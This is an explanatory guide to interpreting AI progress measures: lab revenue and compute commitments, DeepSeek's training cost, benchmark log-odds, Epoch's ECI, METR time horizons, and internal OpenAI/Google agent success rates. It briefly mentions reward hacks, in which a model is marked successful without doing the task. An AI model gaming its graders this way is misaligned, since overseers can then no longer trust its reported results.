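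To tell whether a company is spending mainly to keep up with rivals or because it expects large returns from AI, readers have to look at what it does when a major rival cuts back. A company that is mainly keeping up should cut its own plans too, while one that expects large returns should continue, and might buy the capacity its rival gave up. The test works only if the rival cut back for reasons specific to it, such as trouble raising money, because bad news about AI would give every company a reason to cut.

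Revenue shows whether customers find AI worth paying for, and Todd calls it the indicator "hardest to game". By Todd's count, the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2× in 2024, 4.7× in 2025 and an annualised 8× in early 2026. Most of the acceleration came from Anthropic, and Todd asked whether it would continue once Anthropic had caught up with OpenAI.

Later figures suggest a slowdown. Fortune (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports from a securities filing that Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Quarterly growth fell from 144% in the second quarter to about 47% in the third. If revenue kept growing at 47% a quarter, it would still increase about 4.7-fold in a year. The company made an operating loss of $567 million and disclosed about $895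 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure.

Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the same quarter, and that this spending is growing 4× a year. The $895 billion in commitments would last 22 years at that quarter's pace, but only about two and a half if spending keeps quadrupling each year. Revenue growth of 4.7× a year would keep up. If revenue growth fell to 20% a quarter, or about 2.1× a year, while compute spending kept quadrupling, compute alone would exceed revenue within ten months. Quarterly revenue growth is therefore a better early sign of trouble than the size of the commitments. Anthropic could also slow its spending, and Epoch AI, using Anthropic as its case, concluded in August 2026 that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute.

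Revenue is a weaker guide to dangerous capabilities. A developer earns no sales revenue from a model it keeps in-house, and a free model that helps an attacker may generate no revenue for anyone.

### The dispute over DeepSeek's training cost

According to DeepSeek's December 2024 technical report, training DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours, which would cost $5.6 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. In January 2025 the company released R1, a reasoning model built on V3 that performed nearly as well as OpenAI's o1, and many commentators cited the V3 figure as the cost of R1. On 27 January the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value.

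Some people took DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure as proof that American export controls had failed, since a Chinese company had nearly matched the leaders using restricted chips. Pooley (2025), in *AI Just Got 90 to 99.99 Percent Cheaper*, took it to show a sudden collapse in cost, which he attributed to three innovations at DeepSeek. Amodei, whose company competes with DeepSeek and who supports the controls, replied that the figure fit the existing trend. Others objected that it covered only a small part of DeepSeek's spending.

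The figure itself was plausible. The formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for V3, and to complete them in 2.788 million hours the chips would have had to run at about a third of their peak 16-bit speed, which is normal for a large run. (DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in a faster 8-bit format, so the chips had time to spare.)

Amodei reasoned that if costs fell about fourfold a year, and V3 was about a factor of two behind the best American models of a year earlier, V3 should have cost about an eighth as much as those models. He put the cost of Anthropic's own model from that period at a few tens of millions of dollars, so a few million for V3 was unsurprising. Efficiency estimates published since then mostly match or exceed his rate, which supports his reasoning. Epoch AI likewise finds it less mysterious that DeepSeek came close to o1 within months, especially if DeepSeek relied heavily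 on distillation. The choice of comparison still matters. V3 used less than a tenth of the compute of Llama 3.1, which was released five months earlier, so anyone who started by comparing those two models would have seen a dramatic break from the trend.

The critics of the accounting were also right, and DeepSeek had stated in its report that the cost excluded earlier research and experiments. OpenAI's 2024 compute budget of $5 billion was about 25 times Epoch AI's illustrative $200 million for pretraining GPT-4.5, which shows how large that omission can be. Many people compared DeepSeek's final run with an American company's whole budget, which greatly exaggerated the gap.

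The claim about export controls has held up worst. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800 chips, which Nvidia could legally sell in China until October 2023, so its training run is weak evidence about the stricter rules that followed. According to Bogaart and colleagues, the United States has received 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022, and China about 10%. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's large data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. Smugglers have still got some chips past the controls. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that $3 billion worth reached China through Malaysia.

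The controls have coincided with a large gap in computing power, yet the best American model led by only 2.7% in March 2026. If the controls are meant to limit how many AI systems China can train and run, the evidence since 2025 is fairly encouraging. If they are meant to keep China from reaching a particular capability, they probably delay it by only months, because China catches up quickly.

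## Reading benchmark scores and time horizons

In March 2026, the best American model's test score was ahead of the best Chinese model's by 2.7%. This lead shows which model ranked higher but not how much better it was, because one point on a test doesn't always represent the same amount of improvement. Disputes about the pace of AI are usually about how large an improvement is, so the answer can depend on the choice of scale.

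### Why scores lack a natural unit

Suppose one model completes 20 of a test's 100 tasks and another completes 40. The second model looks twice as good. If the test's designers add 50 easy tasks that both models complete, the scores become 47% and 60%, and the second model looks less than a third better. Adding the tasks changed the ratio of the scores without changing the models or their ranking.

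Analysts often convert scores to log-odds. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. The conversion changes which differences between scores look large.

| Change in score | Plain difference | Odds of success | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% to 4% | 2 points | 0.020 to 0.042 | 0.71 |
| 10% to 20% | 10 points | 0.11 to 0.25 | 0.81 |
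| 50% to 60% | 10 points | 1.0 to 1.5 | 0.41 |
| 96% to 98% | 2 points | 24 to 49 | 0.71 |

A rise from 10% to 20% is five times as large as a rise from 2% to 4% in percentage points, but the two are nearly equal in log-odds.

The right scale for an official to use depends on the risk. A hacker who can see whether an attack worked, and can try again, needs about 50 attempts at a 2% success rate and 25 at 4%, or 10 at 10% and 5 at 20%. In both cases, doubling the success rate halves the number of attempts. A hospital that cannot check every answer a model gives cares about the failure rate, which falls only from 98% to 96% in the first case and from 90% to 80% in the second. All four failure rates are too high for the hospital to use any of these models.

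Log-odds do not remove the effect of task choice. In the example of the 50 easy tasks, the gap between the two models shrinks from 0.98 to 0.54. Task choice can also bias a test from the start. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), which introduced METR's time horizons, points out that the designers of some benchmarks kept only the problems that the best models of the day got wrong. Scores on such a test start low, so part of any steep early rise comes from this selection.

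Scores lose information at both ends of the scale. A model that scores 0% may be close to its first success or years away from it. Kwa and colleagues had to add 66 tasks that take a person 1 to 30 seconds to measure models from before 2023. At the top end, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. Faulty tasks can also lower the highest possible score. If 2% of a benchmark's tasks are impossible, even a perfect model would score only 98%.

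Contamination occurs when a test's questions or answers appear in a model's training data. A model that has memorised 20 answers out of 100 and can solve 40% of the other questions will score 52%. The risk is greatest for public tests. SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming benchmark, takes its tasks from well-known open-source projects, so the published fixes may be in a model's training data.

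Developers can also prepare a model for a test without training on its questions, by using reinforcement learning on similar tasks that a program can grade. This may explain part of the recent acceleration in AI progress. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, but warned that it may not have accelerated as much on work whose results are harder to check.

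Measuring gaps between models in months is one way to avoid the problem of units. If a Chinese model reaches in October the score that the best American model reached in April, it is six months behind on that test, regardless of how the designers set the scale. The method fails once both models approach the maximum score.

### How the ECI joins benchmarks

The ECI applies log-odds to many benchmarks at once. It gives each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, a. It then assumes that:

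expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

A model whose capability (C) equals a benchmark's difficulty (D) should score 50%. The slope (a) determines how fast scores climb as capability passes that level. Epoch's software searches for the values of C, D and a that best fit all the scores it has. The models don't all have to take the same tests. If an old model and a new one have no test in common, a third model that shares a test with each can link the two, much as chess ratings link players who have never met.

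The size of an ECI point is a convention. Epoch originally gave GPT-5 a score of 2.7, then changed the scale and now gives it 150. A model at 165 is therefore not 10% more capable than one at 150. Differences between scores are meaningful, though, because a given number of points adds a fixed amount to the log-odds on any one benchmark. Suppose a model at 150 scores 27% on some test and a model at 160 scores 50%. The ECI formula then predicts 73% for a model at 170, 88% at 180 and 95% at 190.

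Those predictions depend on the assumption that scores on every benchmark follow the same S-shaped curve, shifted or stretched. Benchmarks fit this curve only roughly. The ECI also relies on this assumption to separate progress in models from changes in tests, since designers keep writing new tests aimed at what current models find hard. An analyst can use the ECI to rank models and estimate lags in months with some confidence, but should treat a small bend in its trend with caution.

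### From human working times to a time horizon

The ECI covers many subjects, but a point on its scale has no intuitive meaning. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes METR's alternative as anchoring capability to human working time, an outside scale that people understand.

METR starts by timing people. Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software. They included picking out a certain type of file from four names, which takes 3 seconds, and making a tool for testing trading strategies run much faster, which takes 8 hours. Skilled professionals made more than 800 timed attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. (If two people take one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half.) The researchers estimated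 the length of 21 tasks that had no human timings.

Next, AI agents attempt the same tasks. An agent is a model combined with software that lets it use tools. In the original study, each agent tried each task about eight times, and a program marked every attempt as a success or a failure. METR also looks for reward hacks, in which a model is marked as successful without doing the task.

METR then fits a logistic curve that relates an agent's chance of success to the logarithm of task length:

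ln(p / (1 − p)) = β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)

Here p is the chance of success, t is how long the task takes a human, and METR estimates h and β for each agent. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope, β, is how much the log-odds fall each time the task's length doubles.

The 80% horizon comes from the same curve. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39. If the slope is 0.6, the task must be 1.39 / 0.6 = 2.3 doublings shorter than the 50% horizon. Since 2 to the power of 2.3 is about 5, the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% one. Kwa and colleagues found 50% horizons between 4 and 6 times as long as the 80% horizons. The next table applies a slope of 0.6 to an agent with a 50% horizon of 27 hours.

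| Required success rate | How many times shorter than the 50% horizon | Task length |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 27 hours |
| 80% | 5 | 5.4 hours |
| 90% | 13 | 2.1 hours |
| 98% | 90 | 18 minutes |

The last row is mostly extrapolation. In a January note on the limits of the method, METR (2026) estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task lengths, with almost no faulty tasks among them. Fitting a different curve would also change the estimates. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposes that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a task would take a human. On that assumption, the same agent would have an 80% horizon of 8.7 hours and a 98% horizon of 47 minutes. METR's published 80% figures cannot show which curve is better, because METR calculates them from the logistic curve.

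Finally, METR plots each agent's horizon against the model's release date and fits a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons. The slope of that line gives the doubling time. The logarithm of h has the same role in METR's formula as C has in the ECI's. The same steady growth in capability can therefore appear as a straight line on an ECI chart and as a steep upward curve on a chart of horizons in hours.

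### The results so far

The first version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, published in March 2025, put the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then among the best models, at about 50 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019 (207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days). Horizons had risen from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, which a later version of the paper added. Its horizon was above the trend line, a possible sign that growth had sped up.

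METR's January 2026 revision, *Time Horizon 1.1*, increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228. The doubling time since 2019 barely changed, at 196 days, but it fell from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023, and from 109 to 89 for those released since 2024. The models had not changed, but the new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the line between them steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

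By spring the models were outgrowing the new set too, and the intervals widened.

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The last row comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). In May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, and began to warn in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The top of that interval is 6.5 times the bottom, or 2.7 doublings. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, that is almost ten months of progress.

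Such noise makes it hard to draw conclusions from any one model. Cotra, who works at METR, forecast in January that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026. When Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours within weeks, Cotra decided the forecasts had been much too conservative. By November the longest horizon was 27 hours, close to the original forecast, although METR measured it on different tasks.

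That figure comes from Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November update, which tested public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The update put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. At that rate, time horizons grow about tenfold in a year, compared with about 3.3-fold when they double every seven months. After the January revision, *METR Time Horizons* had also put growth at about tenfold a year, but predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a sizeable share of developers' computing power. The November figure shows no sign of that slowdown yet.

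The update also covered tasks that need judgement or give slow feedback, and the models did worse on them. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its researchers did not consider any of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, METR rated the test designs of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

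### Projecting to a month of work

A working month is about 167 hours. For a time horizon to grow from 27 hours to that length, it must increase 6.2-fold, or double 2.63 times. At 3.6 months per doubling, this would take about 9.5 months, until September 2027. At seven months per doubling, it would take about 18 months, until around June 2028. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues projected the same milestone for between mid-2028 and mid-2031, so even the slower rate now gives a date at the early end of their range.

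The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- Growth stays exponential. METR chose an exponential because it fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. Growth could slow down, or it could speed up. METR's January note mentions a good argument that AI able to do everything people can would have an infinite horizon, which no exponential ever reaches.
- The starting point is right. If the true figure today is 13.5 hours, the milestone arrives one doubling later, which means 3.6 or 7 months.
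- Difficulty keeps rising steadily with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian found that it does so over most of METR's range, but that tasks of 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks of 2 minutes. A jump from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. How difficulty behaves at 167 hours is unknown.
- A month-long task is a longer version of a day-long one. METR's tasks are self-contained, while most projects that take people months involve working with others.
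- A success rate of 50% is good enough. With a slope of 0.6, today's 80% horizon is 5.4 hours, and reaching 167 hours takes about 18 months at the fast rate or 35 months at the slow one.

An official should choose the success rate before asking for a date. Raising it from 50% to 80% delays the milestone by about 8 months at the fast doubling rate and 16 months at the slow one. Analysts can argue at length about the doubling time without noticing that they are assuming different success rates.

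### Common misreadings of METR's chart

The hours in a time horizon are human working time, so a 27-hour horizon does not mean that a model can work alone for 27 hours, as people often assume. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a model might finish a 27-hour task in an afternoon.

A 50% horizon reflects an average across tasks, so a model may reliably complete some tasks of that length and reliably fail others. METR looked at tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, close to GPT-5's horizon at the time. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A manager who learned which tasks GPT-5 reliably completed could delegate those with much more confidence than a 50% success rate would justify.

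Managers who cannot sort tasks in this way should be more careful. METR's January note points out that some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, especially when mistakes are costly and hard to spot. Doubling the horizon also does not double the amount of work AI can take over, because a model may need help half as often but with more complicated problems.

Time horizons vary greatly by type of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use. Horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but those for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter. If that ratio still held, a model with a 27-hour horizon in software would have a horizon of 16 to 40 minutes in visual computer use.

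Even within software, the hours on METR's chart are based on how long tasks took skilled people who had never seen the code before. When Kwa and colleagues compared outside contractors with the people who maintained METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix the same problems, and their times were the better guide to AI's performance. By that ratio, a task that takes a newcomer 27 hours might take an experienced employee between 1.5 and 5.4 hours. This largely explains how a model can have a horizon of more than three working days and still disappoint its users.

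A thousand one-hour problems are not equivalent to a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them separately. A model whose time horizon is 10% or 20% above the previous record may not be better, because the confidence intervals are wide. The highest point on METR's chart also may not belong to the most capable model, because METR does not publish a time horizon for every release. In May, it listed Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without one.

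### The main criticisms and METR's replies

There are good grounds for criticizing the human timings. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the 228 tasks lack valid timings and rely on an expert's estimate instead. METR also leaves out failed attempts, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. METR replies that people often failed for irrelevant reasons and that its choices were reasonable and consistent. It accepts, however, that different conventions could change horizons by more than a quarter.

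METR's best defence is that the doubling time barely depends on these choices. If every task takes twice as long as METR recorded, every horizon doubles and the doubling time stays the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested this independently. Counting failed attempts raised horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people raised or lowered them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

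Only an error that grows or shrinks with task length would change the trend. ErnestScribbler could not rule out one such error, which would arise if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger programmers. Long tasks would then look shorter than they are, and progress would look slower than it is. METR's Tom Cunningham has also warned that, because most of the longer tasks have no human timings, errors in their estimated lengths could distort the apparent acceleration of 2025.

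METR concedes the shortage of long tasks more fully than any other criticism. The January revision had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and people had completed timed attempts at only five of them. A model's horizon could therefore depend on a handful of tasks whose length somebody had guessed. In April, Lee (2026) suggested in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that the chart might soon be obsolete. METR responded by building longer tasks for the November update. These let it measure longer horizons, but the 27-hour figure now comes from a different test than the earlier ones. As a rough check, the horizon rose from one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, to 27 hours in November 2026. That is 4.75 doublings in 21 months, or one every 4.4 months, which is slower than the fitted rate of one every 3.6 months but still much faster than one every seven.

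A deeper objection is that the tasks are unlike real work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* complains that people share the chart to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic marking, while most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. METR agrees that an eight-hour horizon would not let AI automate all jobs, and reports that performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole. METR also finds it puzzling that on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming, the price of a task does not predict whether a model will succeed, although more expensive tasks should take longer.

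METR's main evidence in reply is that models improved at a similar rate on messier and less messy tasks, although they did worse on the messier ones. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the task was novel or its surroundings changed while the agent worked. If real work follows the same pattern, the time horizon on real work trails the measured one by a fixed delay. For example, a horizon ten times shorter is 3.3 doublings behind, which is a year at the current rate.

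The strength of the reply depends on the range of tasks behind it, and even METR's messier tasks could be scored by a program. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that the gap is much larger than tenfold and still growing. If Naam is right, the delay will keep getting longer, and METR's doubling time will be too short for forecasting everyday work.

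## Comparing test results with work done in practice

If the gap between tests and everyday work keeps growing, as Naam argues, a minister who plans from METR's chart will expect changes too early. Before reporting a capability trend, an analyst should therefore compare it with what happens when people use the same systems in their jobs. That used to be difficult because AI companies kept most of the relevant records private. In November 2026, data from inside OpenAI and Google made this comparison possible and started an argument about what it showed.

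### What OpenAI and Google measured

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) estimates how often coding agents finish the tasks that OpenAI's researchers give them. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents working without human help completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

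OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a 6 September post with the same main title, describes how the company made its earlier estimates. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a human would need. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. EconoTimes notes that the company updated its method for the November figures.

The condition "without human help" makes a big difference to success rates. In the September post, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed a person to intervene at least once. If that was still true in October, agents completed over 70% of such tasks when people could help, compared with 35% alone. OpenAI estimated that agents succeeded unaided at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users.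 Retellings can easily leave out the condition. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) presented the 25% figure as a 75% failure rate, although agents may have completed many of those tasks after a short correction from a researcher.

METR's logistic curve can turn these success rates into rough time horizons. The calculation below assumes every task in a band has the band's middle length, 2.8 hours for the shorter band and 5.7 hours for the longer one.

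| OpenAI's delegated tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success at 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | |
| Success at 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6× |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3× |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, while the 80% horizon hardly moved. The 80% figures are sensitive to small changes in the data because they lie far below the lengths of the tasks used to estimate them. If the October success rate in the shorter band were 48% instead of 46%, the 80% horizon would be 26 minutes. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) also points out that researchers changed what they delegated between March and October, so some of the improvement may come from better choices about which tasks to hand over, and fitting a different curve would not correct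 for this.

Google gave similar data in the model card for Gemini 4 Argon. Naam's ratios imply an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The similarity makes it less likely that either result is a fluke, but the two companies may share the same errors if they used similar methods.

### How Naam arrived at ratios of 33 and 41

Naam used projections for the other side of the comparison. When METR hasn't published a time horizon for a model, forecasters sometimes estimate one from its ECI score. They can fit a line between the ECI score and the logarithm of the horizon for models that have both figures, then use the line to estimate a new model's horizon. At 80% success, the horizons projected for the companies' own models were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's.

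Naam also made two comparisons that gave larger ratios. AI 2027, a 2025 scenario by the AI Futures Project in which AI quickly overtakes people, implied horizons 111 and 114 times as long as the internal ones. The ECI projection for the best models available on 1 September was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's.

Part of that last gap comes from the projection. Kinniment and colleagues measured a 50% horizon of 27 hours in November. The matching 80% horizon is about 5.4 hours, a fifth of what the ECI projection gives for a date two months earlier. That is 27 times OpenAI's 12 minutes and 36 times Google's 9 minutes. If METR's own measurement replaces the projection, Naam's ratios of 33 and 41 are still about right, but 133 and 177 are too high.

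The choice of success rate matters as well. At 50% success, METR's 27 hours is only about 12 times OpenAI's 2.2 hours.

Naam claims that the gap is growing, which matters more for forecasting than how large it is. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, horizons grow 3.9-fold in seven months. From March to October, OpenAI's internal horizon grew 2.6-fold at 50% success and 1.3-fold at 80%. The gap therefore widened by a factor of about 1.5 at 50% success and 3 at 80%. This supports Naam's claim, but it is weak evidence about the next few years because it covers only two dates and the mix of tasks changed.

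### Objections to the comparison

The two horizons may measure human time differently. METR's hours are those of newcomers to the code, who can take 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates reflect how long its own researchers would need, this difference alone would reduce a ratio of 33 to between 2 and 7. Other differences may make the ratio too low. Researchers probably avoid giving agents tasks that look hopeless, and an AI classifier may be too generous, as an AI judge was when it marked projects for the Remote Labor Index.

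METR had also warned that horizons vary widely between kinds of work. In its January note, METR put Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes, when the best models had horizons of several hours on software tasks. A thirtyfold gap between test tasks and office tasks is consistent with that warning, but it contradicts people who use METR's chart to predict when AI will take over whole jobs.

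The addendum to Naam's post covers three objections from critics, including that the ECI may not be the ideal measure. That objection is a good reason to distrust the largest ratios, but the comparison with METR's direct measurement does not depend on the ECI and still leaves a gap of about thirtyfold.

Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead, so that data from OpenAI and Google understate what the best models can do in practice. Such a lead could affect the comparison with the best models of 1 September, but it cannot explain the ratios of 33 and 41, because Naam matched each company's internal results with projections for the models that company was using. Naam has little Anthropic data to test the objection, and blames the company for publishing less detail than OpenAI and for making METR redact the most compelling evidence from a recent report.

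The third objection is that some of the tasks are impossible. Researchers may ask an agent to use a file that no longer exists, or to make an unworkable idea work. A test designer can remove such tasks, but a company's records will include them. Suppose 15% of delegated tasks are impossible. To succeed at 80% of all tasks, an agent must then complete 94% of the possible ones. With a slope of 0.6, the measured 80% horizon would be five times shorter than if every task were possible, while the 50% horizon would be only a third shorter. Even a modest share of impossible tasks could therefore account for much of Naam's gap. OpenAI could find out by giving its researchers a sample of the short tasks that agents failed and counting how many nobody could finish.

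Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), whom Naam criticises, had updated their forecast eleven days before Naam's post. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they wrote on 10 November that AI would probably surpass the best human research teams during 2027. They changed their minds because of METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic is now making progress. Naam's evidence about task horizons does not refute that estimate, but it raises the question of how agents that need so much help could speed up research so much.

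### Trials, code reviews and freelance projects

A randomised trial can show whether AI makes people faster, which a time horizon cannot. In early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who listed 246 tasks in projects they knew well. METR then randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid the use of AI. The developers took 19% longer on tasks where AI was allowed, but believed afterwards that it had made them 20% faster. The slowdown is now out of date, but the mistaken belief is still a reason to be careful with surveys. In OpenAI's survey of 101 people, for example, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier agents for three months. That suggests that researchers value the agents highly, but it does not measure how much faster the team works.

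METR repeated the trial with newer models. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that the newer models do speed developers up, probably by more than the data suggest. Some developers declined to take part, or held back certain tasks, because they expected AI to help and did not want to work without it. Suppose a developer has two one-hour tasks, and AI would save 50% of the time on one and 10% on the other. The average saving is 30%, but if the developer withholds the first task, the trial will measure only 10%. Many developers also run several agents at once, which makes the time they spend on each task hard to define. Partly for these reasons, METR now considers the design unreliable.

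In one study listed in its *Notes*, METR analysed 5,305 transcripts of its own staff using Claude Code, a coding agent. METR treats the result as an upper limit on the productivity gain, because people may use an agent for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, and the agent doesn't save them any time on those tasks.

In another study, maintainers of software projects reviewed changes written by AI agents, all of which had passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers would have rejected about half. If they rejected half of the passing work at every task length, success could never exceed 50%, and there would be no 80% horizon. METR cautions that this does not show a fixed limit on ability, since agents might have corrected many of the changes after feedback. But the result does show how much a success rate can fall when people judge the work instead of automatic tests.

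The Remote Labor Index also uses human judges, and it covers many kinds of work besides programming. Its top score rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in thirteen months, about a 27-fold increase in the odds of success. Bigger budgets account for an unknown part of that increase, but it would still be hard to explain if AI were improving only on tests that a program can mark.

The index can also be used to roughly check the 50% horizons. If every project took the median 11.5 hours and METR's slope applied, Claude Fable 5.2's score of 41.3% would imply a 50% horizon of about 8 hours. The 21% score of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra would imply 2.5 hours, close to the 2.2 hours calculated from OpenAI's own tasks. The match may be a coincidence, since animation and audio editing are unlike AI research. Anthropic's slightly older Claude Opus 5.5 scored about the same as Astra, so the newest model's lead may be due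 more to its later release than to which company made it.

The index cannot measure what employers do with AI, because nobody depends on the test results and an agent never has to ask a colleague what the client meant. Routine company records can provide some of this information. OpenAI reported in a September post that researchers now ask fewer questions in one of its main internal channels for technical help, and that one team has stopped holding help sessions. Such records are harder to game than a benchmark because people did not create them to measure AI, but these cover only one kind of task.

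### Why tests and practice may disagree

Several explanations could be true at once, but they predict different things.

| Explanation | What should happen next if it is right | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Real tasks are messier than test tasks | The gap stays at a steady multiple, and is widest where instructions are vague | METR found similar growth on messy and tidy tasks, but the gap at OpenAI widened |
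| Agents are unreliable | The gap is wider at 80% success than at 50%, and closes as agents need fewer corrections | The gap is about 12-fold at 50% and 27-fold at 80% |
| People are slow to adopt AI | The same model achieves more as its users gain experience | Use at OpenAI is growing very fast |
| Users choose which tasks to delegate | Success on live tasks drifts away from success on a fixed set | OpenAI says that it cannot rule this out |
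| Developers train models on tasks a program can mark | The gap keeps growing | The gap widened in 2026, but Remote Labor Index scores also rose quickly |

Slow adoption is a poor explanation for the gap at OpenAI. Median daily use per researcher, at list prices, rose from just over $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October, partly because of a switch to more expensive models. The Rundown AI reports that each researcher's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per day. Slow adoption probably matters much more in the wider economy, where many firms have barely begun to use agents.

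Unreliability fits the OpenAI figures best. OpenAI's researchers also complained about agents' poor research judgement and about "AI slop", which suggests that messy tasks play a part. Naam emphasises a form of the last explanation, that tests favour clear-cut tasks because a program has to be able to mark them. OpenAI could separate these explanations from changes in delegation by giving each new model the same sample of tasks that its researchers delegated in March. If success rises much faster on the old tasks than on current ones, researchers are handing over harder work, and the published trend understates progress.

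### What to tell a decision maker

When tests and practice disagree, the analyst should report both results and say which one suits the decision. An average of 27 hours and 12 minutes would describe nothing that anyone has observed. A note to a labour minister might read:

On self-contained software tasks, the best public AI models succeed half the time at work that takes a skilled newcomer 27 hours, and 80% of the time at work that takes about five hours. Agents working alone on tasks that OpenAI's researchers delegated in October succeeded half the time when the task was about two hours long, and 80% of the time when it was about 15 minutes long. Unsupervised use in ordinary jobs will probably follow the OpenAI figures. If agents at OpenAI succeed 80% of the time at tasks longer than an hour by mid-2027, that would be a reason to revise this view.

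A minister responsible for cybersecurity should give more weight to the test results, because attackers can retry after a failure and pick targets that suit the model. OpenAI's 80% horizon would be falsely reassuring here.

Neither set of figures shows how fast a whole organisation will improve. Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, argues that people mistake delegating tasks for automating a process or making faster progress. In this view, AI can take over any task that people understand well enough to specify, but humans still do the work between those tasks, which is hard to write down and limits the overall speed. Narayanan cites software engineering as a precedent. At many companies AI now writes nearly all the code, yet they release software only moderately faster, and it is unclear whether the products have become better for users.

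## A worked case: is AI speeding up AI research at Anthropic?

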